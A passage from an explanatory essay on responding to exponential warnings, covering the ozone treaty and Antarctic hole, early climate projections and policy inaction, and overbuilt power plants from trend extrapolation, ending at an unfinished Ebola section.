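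Proof of harm would have come too late to be of much use. CFCs released during the wait would stay in the air for a human lifetime or longer, and the amount in the air would keep rising even after governments began to cut emissions. Nobody could promise that waiting would soon produce better information, either.

The objection about substitutes was weaker. European companies said there was no alternative to CFCs in spray cans, but Andersen and colleagues point out that the European sprays sold in America had contained none since the ban. The objection was stronger for refrigerators and electronics, because nobody yet made the replacements in quantity.

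### Why governments agreed

Shared science was probably necessary for a treaty. In 1984, American agencies and several international bodies began a nearly 1,100-page assessment by about 150 scientists from many countries. Haas argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials persuaded the US government and DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, and that this changed the choices everyone else faced. But European governments had the same assessment and drew the opposite conclusion, so the science alone cannot explain who acted first.

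The problem was politically hard to dismiss because people understood skin cancer. Late in the negotiations, opponents of controls within the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position, arguing in part that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress and the press ridiculed them, and President Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls. European governments felt much less pressure for years, although Europeans also get skin cancer. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem".

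Bargaining was easier because only a few companies made the chemicals, whereas almost every business and household burned fossil fuels. After DuPont asked in 1972 where the gases went, nineteen companies set up a joint research fund, which eventually spent at least $20 million. But a few large companies can also organise to block a treaty, as they did in Europe, so having few producers seems to have strengthened whichever side they took.

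American industry made an important change in September 1986, when the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs, accepted international controls. DuPont also issued a new position statement that year. Benedick says American companies recognised the growing scientific consensus. They also had a commercial reason to accept international controls. The EPA had the legal power to act on its own, and in early 1987 senators introduced bills to restrict CFCs. If the United States was going to regulate anyway, American manufacturers were better off with rules that also bound their European competitors, ICI and Atochem.

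The price of substitutes was another reason to restrict CFCs. A team of experts from five countries estimated in 1987 that new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. A refrigerator contained roughly a kilogram, including its foam, so switching would add only a few dollars to its price. But customers would not pay several times more for a coolant that worked no better, and manufacturers would not build factories to make one, unless a treaty made CFCs scarce. Four months after countries signed the treaty, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington, and AT&T soon announced that it could clean circuit boards with a product made from citrus fruit.

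Chemical companies had spent a decade fighting restrictions, so the timing doesn't fit some sceptics' later claim that the companies had invented the ozone problem to sell new patented products.

The basic theory and the fears about cancer were more than ten years old by 1986, so they can't explain why agreement came when it did. The shift in American industry, under the threat of American law, better explains the timing. The treaty's design then made it easier for reluctant governments to sign. It required only a 50% cut, and expert panels would review the evidence at least every four years from 1990. Governments that thought the science weak could expect to hear if it got weaker, and those that wanted a complete phase-out could expect another chance to seek one.

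### Did the Antarctic ozone hole bring about the treaty?

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen about 40% below its level in the 1960s. No model had predicted this loss, which appeared each September and October and then mostly reversed.

Historians disagree about how much the discovery of the ozone hole influenced the treaty. Benedick says most scientists considered the hole an anomaly during the negotiations, because it did not fit the theory and could have had natural causes. The Würzburg report supports his account, since none of its models produced a hole and it mentioned only in general terms that unexplained changes might occur. The treaty's terms also support it. A government convinced that CFCs were already destroying ozone on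 this scale would probably not have settled for halving them by the end of the century.

Governments that had refused any limits in March 1985 accepted binding ones 30 months later, and the most dramatic event in between was the discovery of the ozone hole. Andersen and colleagues describe how Farman organised news conferences and confidently blamed CFCs before anyone had proved the connection, while NASA's images of the hole spread around the world. In 1986, 79 environmental groups in Europe and America called for a complete phase-out within ten years. But by then emissions had started growing again, the large scientific assessment had come out, and American industry had switched to supporting limits. The hole probably made delay harder to defend in public, even though negotiators left it out of their calculations.

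The ozone hole's effect on events after the treaty is much clearer. While diplomats were finishing the treaty, scientists were flying instruments through the hole on a converted spy plane. About two weeks after the signing, they reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs and halons were responsible for the hole, and that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986. DuPont had told senators earlier that month that it saw no need to stop producing CFCs, but within two weeks of the panel's report it announced that it would stop.

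### The satellite readings

A handful of people with ground instruments announced the Antarctic ozone hole first, although a NASA satellite, Nimbus 7, had been measuring ozone there since the late 1970s. Benedick gives the popular explanation that the satellite's software automatically rejected any reading far below what was possible according to the models, and so discarded the data showing the hole.

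NASA scientists who worked on the data, including Richard McPeters, have disputed this. They say the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead) as suspect but did not delete them. In 1984 the team noticed a sudden rise in flagged readings for October 1983, concluded that they were real and prepared to present them at a conference, but Farman's paper came out first. Andersen and colleagues state that Nimbus 7 registered low ozone in the spring of 1982, which also suggests that the readings were kept.

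NASA's version is more convincing because the agency later produced maps of the hole from those same early years, which it couldn't have done if the data were gone. But the popular story is partly true. Nobody expected such low values, so the software marked them as probable errors, and people took a year or more to examine them properly.

Scientists on the ground were also slow. In 1981, Japanese, British and other stations in Antarctica recorded ozone about 20% below normal, but their scientists neither published the result nor asked colleagues at other stations whether they had seen the same thing. Japanese researchers reported low ozone in 1984 without recognising its importance. The British team hesitated because its figures seemed hard to believe. Most of the detection lag, about four years, came after the instruments had recorded the change.

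### A smooth cause with an abrupt effect

Before industry added more, the stratosphere contained about 0.6 parts of chlorine per billion. Benedick says that this concentration tripled "with no impact whatsoever on ozone", and that the ozone over Antarctica suddenly collapsed once chlorine passed about two parts per billion.

Chlorine normally does limited damage because most of it is in compounds that do not attack ozone. During the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air, which becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form even in the dry stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert the harmless compounds into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in September, it releases a large amount of active chlorine at once.

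The main reaction cycle over Antarctica also differs from the one Molina and Rowland described. It begins when two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine, so its speed depends on the square of their concentration:

rate of ozone loss ∝ [ClO]²

Tripling the active chlorine makes ozone disappear nine times as fast. When there is little chlorine, the loss is too small to distinguish from the large natural variation between years. A hole appears once the reaction is fast enough to destroy most of the ozone before the vortex breaks up in late spring. So "no impact whatsoever" is probably too strong, and "no visible impact" would be safer. The loss also levels off at high chlorine concentrations. Albritton and Kuijpers (1999), in *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology*, explain that the hole stopped getting much worse in the early 1990s because hardly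 any ozone was left to destroy in the lower Antarctic stratosphere.

This danger level depended on chemistry that the models lacked, so nobody could have found it by extending the trend in CFC emissions. It was also far lower than the models implied. In the scenario where every country froze its emissions and the world lost less than 2% of its ozone, UNEP calculated that chlorine would reach about 8 parts per billion, four times the level at which the hole had appeared. If chlorine grows by 5% a year, it doubles every 14 years, so a planner who accepted 8 parts per billion as tolerable would have expected the danger 28 years too late. By 1987 the actual level was close to 3 parts per billion and rising.

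For most of the world, the Montreal Protocol was, as Benedick calls it, preventive action against a speculative future danger. But over Antarctica, chlorine had passed the danger level several years before governments acted, although they did not know this at the time.

### Tightening the treaty

By 1988 it was clear that halving CFCs would not be enough. Even if chlorine stopped rising, the Antarctic hole would return every year indefinitely. To close it, the world had to bring chlorine back down to about two parts per billion.

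Governments changed the treaty repeatedly over the next decade. In London in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs and halons, added other chemicals and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadlines forward. Albritton and Kuijpers compare the chlorine levels projected under each version. Under the original 1987 terms, chlorine would have kept rising through the twenty-first century. The London terms slowed the rise but could still have allowed rapid growth later. Chlorine was expected to peak soon only under the Copenhagen terms. The list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90.

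New substitutes made each round of cuts easier than the last. In 1987 many uses of CFCs had no ready replacement. By 1992 the treaty's technical panel thought companies could stop almost all use of CFCs by 1995–1997, and many multinationals were well ahead of the legal deadlines. The costs turned out much lower than industry had predicted. If governments had insisted on a complete phase-out in 1987, they might have got no treaty, but a fixed 50% cut with no reviews would have failed.

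### How the ozone layer is recovering

The total amount of ozone-depleting gases in the lower atmosphere peaked in about 1994. The peak over Antarctica came around 2000, because air takes several years to get there. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared.

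According to the 2022 international assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to their current policies. Recovery over Antarctica would therefore come nearly 80 years after the treaty was signed. Scientists have published the executive summary of the next assessment, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the full report for release at the end of 2026.

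The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence about the recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the US agency NOAA (2026) ranked the next year's as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA's scientists attribute its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and say it would have been even larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak. They still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

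According to research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), space debris and rising emissions of some ozone-depleting chemicals could delay the ozone layer's full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. These chemicals are used as raw materials in factories, a use the treaty exempts.

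## Why did carbon-emission projections bring so little early restraint?

By 1979 scientists could tell governments roughly how fast carbon dioxide was building up in the air and how much warming would follow. Governments still did little to restrain emissions for decades, mainly because almost the whole economy ran on fossil fuels and nobody had a cheap replacement. The warning was also easier to overlook than most because, although emissions had grown exponentially, the warming they caused came slowly and was at first too small to tell apart from natural variation.

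### The signal in 1979

In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano far from any large city or factory. The concentration has risen every year since. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, gives it as 314 parts per million (ppm) in 1958 and 334 ppm in 1979. About half of the carbon released from fossil fuels over that period stayed in the air.

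Until the oil crisis of 1973, carbon dioxide emissions rose by around 4% a year, doubling every 17 or 18 years. The concentration in the air rose by only about 0.3% a year, because most of the carbon dioxide there predated industry. The Mauna Loa curve, which tracks concentration, therefore sloped gently and didn't show how fast emissions were growing.

In July 1979, after the White House science office asked for advice, MIT meteorologist Jule Charney led a five-day meeting of nine scientists. They estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They looked for an overlooked effect that could make the warming negligible and found none.

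They expected the doubling by about 2030 if fossil fuel use went on growing by 4% a year. Bartlett's formula for using up a fixed stock gives nearly the same date. The group put the level before industry at about 290 ppm, so a doubling meant 580 ppm, or 246 ppm more than in 1979. The concentration was then rising by roughly 1.3 ppm a year. If that yearly rise grew by 4% a year, the time left was

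(1/0.04) · ln(0.04 · 246/1.3 + 1) ≈ 54 years

| Yearly growth in fossil fuel use | Doubling date according to Charney and colleagues | Date from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 2030 | 2033 |
| 2% | 15 to 20 years later | 2057 |
| None | well into the twenty-second century | 2168 |

So the date depended heavily on a growth rate that climate scientists had no special ability to predict. Charney's group said it did not consider itself competent to forecast how society would behave.

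### Why an exponential cause gave a gentle signal

Carbon dioxide warms the surface by absorbing heat that would otherwise escape to space. At the wavelengths it absorbs best, the air already contains enough to block nearly all of that heat, so extra gas acts mostly at the edges of that range. Each additional tonne therefore does a little less than the one before. A common approximation for the added warming influence, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, is

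5.35 · ln(C/C0)

where C is the concentration and C0 is the level before industry. Doubling the concentration adds 5.35 · ln 2, or about 3.7 watts, whether it goes from 280 to 560 ppm or from 560 to 1,120. Charney and colleagues used about 4 watts.

If the concentration grows at a constant rate g, then C = C0 · e^(gt) and the formula becomes

5.35 · g · t

Steady percentage growth in atmospheric carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming influence each decade. At 0.5% a year, roughly today's rate, it adds about 0.27 watts per square metre per decade. An epidemic that doubles every three days, by contrast, soon produces case counts that nobody can overlook.

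By 1979 the expected effect was still small. At 3°C per doubling, the rise from 290 to 334 ppm would eventually cause

3 · log2(334/290) ≈ 0.6°C

Much of the warming had not happened yet, because the oceans take a long time to warm. Cess and Goldenberg (1981) cite an estimate that this would delay it by a few years to a decade, while Charney's group thought several decades quite possible. John Hoffman and Stephen Seidel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in a chapter of *The Greenhouse Effect* (Abrahamson and Ciborowski, 1988) that people had released at least half of the extra greenhouse gases in the air within the previous two decades, so the world was already committed to warming that thermometers could not yet measure.

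The ocean delay is like the detection lag in an epidemic, but far longer. Charney and colleagues warned that the first clear sign might come only after an appreciable change in climate had become inevitable. In his foreword to their report, Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board, wrote that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

A smooth trend could also lead to sudden harm. The National Academies' *Energy and Climate* (1977) raised the possibility that climate changes in steps, so that a slow change might come just before an abrupt one. Even so, the report said its findings should lead "neither to panic nor to complacency", and the National Academies mainly called for more research.

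### The two reports of October 1983

Two official American reports came out within days of each other in October 1983. The EPA published *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, by Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes, and the National Academy of Sciences published *Changing Climate*, by a committee that Congress had asked for in 1980. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*, the EPA report was the government's first warning of serious consequences.

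The two reports differed less about carbon dioxide than their reputations suggest:

| | EPA | National Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide doubles | by 2060 | around 2070 |
| Warming | 2°C by about 2040, over 5°C by 2100 | 1.5 to 4.5°C per doubling, probably in the lower part of that range |
| Sea-level rise | 48 to 380 cm by 2100 | about 70 cm in a century |
| Change in energy policy now | no | no |

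Part of the ten-year gap in the first row arises because the Academy used 600 ppm as its doubled carbon dioxide level. The EPA also assumed that the climate was somewhat more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and included large contributions from other gases such as methane. Those contributions were very uncertain, and the agency calculated that they could bring 2°C of warming forward by 15 years or delay it by 30.

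Seidel and Keyes tested whether specific energy policies could slow the warming. Einhorn and Charo, in *Carbon Dioxide and the Greenhouse Effect*, give the results:

| Policy | Delay in reaching 2°C |
|---|---|
| Fuel taxes of up to 100%, depending on carbon content | too small to measure |
| Taxes twice as high in every country | 5 years |
| Ban on shale oil | insignificant |
| Ban on coal, phased in over 20 years | 15 years |

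An EPA report concluded that only a ban on both coal and shale oil from 2000 would do much good, and that this was economically and politically infeasible. It therefore advised speeding up research on adapting to a warmer climate. Although the report recommended no restrictions on fossil fuels, Reagan administration officials called it "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Gizmodo.

Judging policies by how many years they would delay a 2°C warming made restraint look less effective than it was. Much of the warming before 2040 would come from gases already in the air and power stations already running, which no new policy could quickly change. By 2100, a ban on coal and shale oil would have cut the projected warming from 5°C to 3.5°C. Hoffman and Seidel later wrote that preventive policies could work, but only by reducing the size of the warming in the twenty-first century. A commentator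 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also objected to the widespread view that the EPA report "Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?" had answered "not much".

The Academy committee, under the physicist William Nierenberg, called for "concern, but not panic". It recommended more research, including on alternative fuels, and suggested that other greenhouse gases might be easier to control first. Its members had several reasons for not asking for cuts in fossil fuel use:

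- The economist William Nordhaus projected slower growth in emissions than earlier studies had.
- A panel on detection found that the temperature record did not yet confirm any warming from carbon dioxide.
- The agriculture chapter foresaw little harm to American farming, apart from possible shortages of water for irrigation.
- Thomas Schelling, another economist, argued that the world might have very different problems in 50 or 100 years.

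Historians disagree about whether this was a fair summary of the science. In 2008 Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that Nierenberg had played down the physical scientists' concerns for political reasons. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) replies that the whole committee endorsed the conclusions. Its first author is the chairman's son and has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the documents mostly support him on this point. Nearly all the outside reviewers thought the tone about right. Of the two who didn't, one wanted the committee to play the problem down more, and the other, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that the draft gave an impression of "let's cool it".

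The committee was also worried, writing that "we may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined". But the administration used the committee's report to dismiss the EPA's, which was easy because the calmer report came from a more prestigious body. Joseph Smagorinsky, who wrote the Academy's chapter on climate models, helped by saying that the EPA was "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers".

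### How the early projections turned out

Nordhaus predicted the growth of emissions more accurately than people who extended the old trend. One influential projection from the 1970s assumed that emissions would grow 4.3% a year indefinitely, which would have doubled carbon dioxide by 2035. Nordhaus instead gave low, medium and high values to population growth, economic growth and the ease of switching fuels, then ran many combinations. His average case reached 600 ppm around 2070. As with Moore's 1975 forecast, examining the causes of growth worked better than extending the curve.

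The Academy did less well on the climate itself. Scientists now estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, as Charney's group had, and most consider the bottom of the old range very unlikely.

In 1988 James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, published projections for three scenarios. Scenario A assumed that greenhouse gas emissions would keep growing exponentially at about 1.5% a year. Scenario B, which Hansen considered the most plausible, assumed that growth would slow, so that the warming influence would increase by a roughly steady amount each year. Scenario C assumed cuts deep enough to stop the warming influence from increasing after 2000.

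Scientists were better at predicting how the climate would respond to emissions than how much people would emit. Scenario B of Hansen's model predicted about 50% more warming over the next three decades than occurred. In a 2020 review of old climate models, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues found that most of the error came from overestimating future emissions of methane and CFCs. The Montreal Protocol was one reason CFC levels ended up lower. Given actual emissions, Hansen's model would have agreed with the observations. The same was true of 14 of the 17 projections in the review, which dated from 1970 to 2007.

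The oil company Exxon had similar projections. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the temperature forecasts that company scientists recorded or produced between 1977 and 2003 with later measurements. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the test. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, close to what happened. The paper also gave each forecast a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's forecasts averaged 72%, while Hansen's three scenarios scored between 38% and 66%.

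Exxon replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong, and that critics have recast honest internal debates as a disinformation campaign. It also cited a New York judge who had ruled in its favour in 2019 and had praised its staff's diligence. That ruling has little bearing on the projections, because the case was about whether Exxon had misled investors over the costs of future climate rules. Exxon did not identify any errors in the scores in its reply.

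The study shows that Exxon's managers had access to a good forecast while the company was publicly emphasising doubt. The comparison with Hansen does not mean that Exxon had better science than NASA, since some of the forecasts in its files were copies of outside scientists' work, and its own models resembled those that universities were using. Other oil companies had much the same information. In an internal document from 1988, Shell noted reasonable scientific agreement that greenhouse gases would cause warming, but no consensus on how much.

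### Emissions up to 2026

After 1973, emissions never regained their earlier growth rate for long. They fell in the early 1980s after a second jump in oil prices, then grew slowly until China's industrial boom pushed growth in fossil emissions to nearly 3% a year in the 2000s. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) reports that total emissions, including those from clearing forests, grew by 0.3% a year in the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before.

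Fossil emissions are likely to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so they may not fall at all. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) links the fall to the Iran conflict, which has reduced oil use. Total emissions are still going up, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because emissions from land use are rising.

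Still, fossil emissions have grown much more slowly since 1979, roughly doubling in 47 years. If they had kept growing by 4% a year, they would now be above 120 billion tonnes, about three times the actual figure.

The concentration keeps rising because carbon dioxide accumulates. It will average 427.7 ppm in 2026, which is 54% above the level before industry, and CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* puts this year's increase at 2.2 ppm. Bartlett's formula, starting from 1979, gives about 515 ppm for 2026 with 4% growth in emissions and about 435 ppm with 2% growth. The world has ended up slightly below the lower path. But because the warming influence rises with the logarithm, a 54% increase in concentration has already produced

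log2(1.54) ≈ 0.62

or 62%, of the effect of a full doubling.

### Why governments did so little

Carbon dioxide was much harder to restrict than CFCs because, as Hoffman and Seidel noted, fossil fuels supplied almost 90% of the world's commercial energy. Enormous sums had already been invested in mines, pipelines, power stations and cars, and estimates from earlier transitions suggested that one dominant source of energy takes about 50 years to replace another. Hoffman and Seidel calculated that even a worldwide 300% tax on fossil fuels would reduce emissions in 2025 by only about a third.

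In the late 1970s the American government was trying to increase coal use. President Carter wanted to replace imported oil, and in 1980 Congress set a goal of making 2 million barrels a day of synthetic fuel by 1992, largely from coal and shale. Also in 1980, a senior EPA official wrote approvingly of plans to triple coal use by 1995, without mentioning carbon dioxide. Oil shortages were causing queues at petrol stations, while climate change had no effects yet that voters could see.

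Some analysts thought that cheaper options already existed. In the same volume as Hoffman and Seidel, Robert Williams and colleagues described a world that saved enough energy with existing or nearly finished technology to keep total energy use in 2020 about the same as in the 1980s. They calculated that carbon dioxide would then reach only 388 ppm in 2020, compared with the actual figure of about 414. Hoffman and Seidel objected that people often fail to make investments that look profitable on paper. Tenants won't insulate a landlord's house, for example, and homeowners have to find a competent builder and take time off work. This objection has held up fairly well, but it supports building standards and subsidies as much as it supports doing nothing.

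France shows that a country could replace fossil fuels in one large sector much faster than the 50-year estimate implies. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from under a tenth in the mid-1970s to about three quarters by 1990, and the country's fossil emissions fell by more than a fifth during the 1980s. The government did this to avoid depending on imported oil, not to protect the climate. So cost and technology alone can't explain why other countries did so little, although nuclear power was expensive, many voters opposed it, and it could not run cars or aeroplanes.

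The delay before the harm also made action easy to postpone. Einhorn and Charo observed that legislators weigh the size and certainty of a risk against the cost of preventing it, which favours waiting when the risk is remote. Economists similarly discount future harm. At 5% a year, $100 of damage 70 years from now counts as about $3 today. A politician who used that rate could accept the EPA report's findings and still oppose an expensive coal ban.

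No country could solve the problem alone. Chen, an engineer at the University of Michigan, pointed out that even the United States produced only a little over a quarter of fossil emissions. Hoffman and Seidel reported that a 15% cut in American fossil fuel use would lower world emissions by just 3%. Most of that gap reflects the American share of emissions, since 15% of a quarter is less than 4%, but Hoffman and Seidel attributed it to falling fuel prices, which would encourage other countries to burn more. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set such limits.

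Organised opposition mattered mostly after 1988. Oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to fight limits on emissions, and Exxon ran newspaper advertisements stressing uncertainty. These campaigns probably helped turn a technical question into a partisan one in the United States. But they cannot explain the first decade of inaction, when industry had hardly begun to campaign because no government was proposing serious limits.

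The lack of cheap substitutes probably mattered most. Since 1980 the price of solar panels has fallen by more than 99%, and the Global Carbon Budget team finds that solar and wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand. Countries on every continent are reducing emissions while their economies grow, even though getting everyone to agree is as hard as ever. But German subsidies and Chinese factories did much to bring down the price of solar panels in the 2000s, and governments could have started paying for that earlier.

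### Was it reasonable to wait in 1983?

In 1980, an Academy panel led by Schelling gave the best short argument for waiting: "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." In 1983 nobody had clearly detected the warming, estimates of its eventual size differed by a factor of three, and the only policy that seemed effective was a ban on coal. Carter's synthetic fuel programme, which would have greatly increased US emissions, had collapsed. Emissions growth had also slowed. A government that imposed severe restrictions might have paid heavily to address a problem that later technology could solve cheaply.

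The economist Lester Lave drew a different conclusion from the delays. According to Einhorn and Charo, he expected scientists to need until about 2000 to confirm the warming, and countries to need decades to agree and decades more to change fuels. Lave therefore thought prevention was hopeless and recommended adapting, though the same delays could equally be a reason to start prevention at once.

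Which conclusion is right depends mostly on the growth rate. Suppose that the danger level is a doubling of carbon dioxide, or 290 ppm above the level before industry, and that replacing fossil fuels takes 50 years. (Governments had no agreed danger level in 1983, so this is only an illustration.) If the excess doubles every 17.5 years, the latest point to act is

290 · 2^(−50/17.5) ≈ 40 ppm

above the original level. The excess in 1979 was already 44 ppm. If it doubles every 35 years instead, the figure is about 108 ppm, which the world passed around 2014. The formula is somewhat too strict here, because emissions would start to fall long before the last coal plant closed. But it shows why Nordhaus's slower growth made such a difference: someone who believed in 4% growth had no time left, and someone who expected 2% could reasonably spend a decade on research.

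Scientists learned a good deal in that decade, though more slowly than Schelling's phrase suggests. In the early 1990s the National Academies could not say with high confidence whether greenhouse gases had caused the previous century's 0.3 to 0.6°C of warming. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, found "a discernible human influence on global climate". After that, it was much harder to defend waiting for proof that the warming was real.

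Waiting was therefore defensible in 1983 if it meant following the Academy committee's recommendations, which included developing alternatives to fossil fuels. The United States did expand its climate research, but during the 1980s it cut federal spending on renewable energy research, the work most likely to produce those alternatives, by well over half.

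## How often is acting on an exponential a mistake?

Nobody knows how often acting on an exponential is a mistake, because nobody has kept a full list of exponential warnings that includes the forgotten ones. Existing records suggest that long extrapolations often overshoot, since growth can slow for reasons that early data don't show. American utilities lost billions of dollars by building power stations for demand that never came. But a forecast can be far too high and still be worth acting on. The response to Ebola in 2014 was probably worth its cost, even though the epidemic was far smaller than the best-known projection.

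### Why early data can't show the bend

Many things that grow exponentially at first run into a limit. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a new product runs out of buyers. The simplest model of this is the logistic curve, on which a quantity of size N with a ceiling K grows at the rate

r(1 − N/K)

where r is the growth rate when the quantity is tiny. At half the ceiling, growth is half as fast as at the start. At a tenth of the ceiling it has slowed by only 10%, which would lengthen a doubling time of 3 days to about 3.3. The early COVID-19 estimates for Europe varied by far more than that, so a change that small would have been lost in the noise. The absolute increases also keep getting larger until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, so anyone watching the raw numbers sees growth that seems to be speeding up.

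Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and would double every year if nothing limited it, but it has a ceiling of 1,000. An analyst who doesn't know about the ceiling takes the figures for years 0 to 6 and fits a straight line to their logarithms.

| Year | Logistic curve | Exponential fitted to years 0–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 60 | 61 |
| 8 | 204 | 241 |
| 10 | 506 | 945 |
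| 12 | 804 | 3,700 |
| 14 | 943 | 14,600 |

Up to year 6 the two curves never differ by more than 2%. By year 14 the exponential is about 15 times too high.

Suppose that serious harm begins at 2,000. The fitted exponential reaches that level soon after year 11, but the real quantity never does. If a response takes five years to work, it must start by the time the quantity reaches about 65, according to the formula X · 2^(−L/d). Both curves reach 65 shortly after year 6, so decision-makers would have to choose whether to act when they could not tell from the data which curve they were on.

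Fitting a logistic curve instead doesn't help much. Raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 10,000 changes the figure for year 6 only from 60 to 64, so a measurement error of that size can change the estimated ceiling tenfold. Forecasters usually need information besides the trend to find the ceiling, such as the size of the population or, for the clock speeds that stopped rising in the 2000s, the physics of current leakage in transistors. Growth can also slow without any ceiling if whatever was driving it changes.

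### Power stations for demand that never came

American electricity use grew so steadily after the Second World War that utilities could plan by it. According to the American Physical Society, sales rose by 7.5% a year from 1963 to 1973, fast enough to double in a little under ten years. If a plant took ten years to build, a utility that trusted this trend had to order enough capacity for about twice its current demand. But from 1973 to 1993 growth averaged only 2.6% a year, which raises demand by less than a third in ten years.

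By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* suggests that forecasters did not expect the economy to slow, and either thought high electricity prices would be temporary or underestimated how much customers would respond to them.

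The industry adjusted its forecasts slowly. Utilities surveyed in 1977 expected growth of 5.7% a year over the following decade, and they lowered that to 4.0% in 1980 and 2.2% in 1985, according to figures from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) note in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* that the projections since 1974 had all been too high and that the industry had lowered its forecast growth rate every year. The International Energy Agency's solar scenarios were too low year after year, so professional forecasters can be as slow to accept that a trend has ended as they are to accept that one is continuing.

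The Pacific Northwest suffered the worst losses. It had relied on cheap power from dams, and by the 1960s it was running out of places to build them. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold the dams' electricity, warned of shortages, and in 1968 it and its customers announced a plan for 20 nuclear plants and two coal plants. The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency of local public utilities, began building five reactors. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983) reports that planners had expected demand to grow by 7% a year in the 1970s. It grew by 4%, and forecasters then expected 2% a year for the rest of the century.

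The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, describes the forecasting of the early 1970s as "pretty much straight-line thinking". The forecasts also looked better supported than they were. Bonneville prepared them for many small utilities. The utilities sent them to a regional committee, which added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville.

Seattle decided differently because an environmental group sued the city and settled in return for an independent study of demand. The study, published in January 1976, predicted that people would use less electricity as it became more expensive, and that conservation could replace some of the new plants. In July the city council voted to stay out of plants 4 and 5. That month, 88 other utilities signed contracts to pay for both, even if the plants never produced power.

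The estimated cost of the five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. Builders were still designing the plants during construction and often had to redo work, and the Supply System was borrowing at very high rates to pay interest on its earlier loans. It cancelled plants 4 and 5 in January 1982. It defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in August 1983, after the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's utilities had never had the authority to sign the contracts. This was the largest municipal default in American history at the time. The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* puts the bondholders' eventual recovery at about 10 cents on the dollar. Only one of the five plants ever ran. In 2020 Bonneville was still paying $87 million a year for two of the unfinished ones, and its debt for the plants runs until 2044.

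Bad forecasting explains only part of this. The plants would have gone over budget even if demand had kept growing, and the default depended on a point of law. But the region would at least have needed the electricity if demand had grown by 7% a year.

Acting on the forecast also helped make it wrong. Bonneville's average wholesale price rose from 0.3 to 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour between 1979 and 1983 as it passed on the cost of the plants, and customers used less electricity. The San Francisco Fed also attributes the slowdown since 1970 to higher prices, but this is less convincing because most of Bonneville's increases came after 1979, and demand had slowed nationwide by then.

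Utilities that trusted the trend in electricity demand in the 1950s and 1960s were right to do so. In the 1950s the United Nations projected that world demand would rise from about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 1952 to 5,000 in 1975 and 19,000 in 2000. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that the 1975 figure was 7% too low and the 2000 figure almost 49% too high. The forecast would still have looked excellent after 23 years.

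### The Ebola projection of 2014

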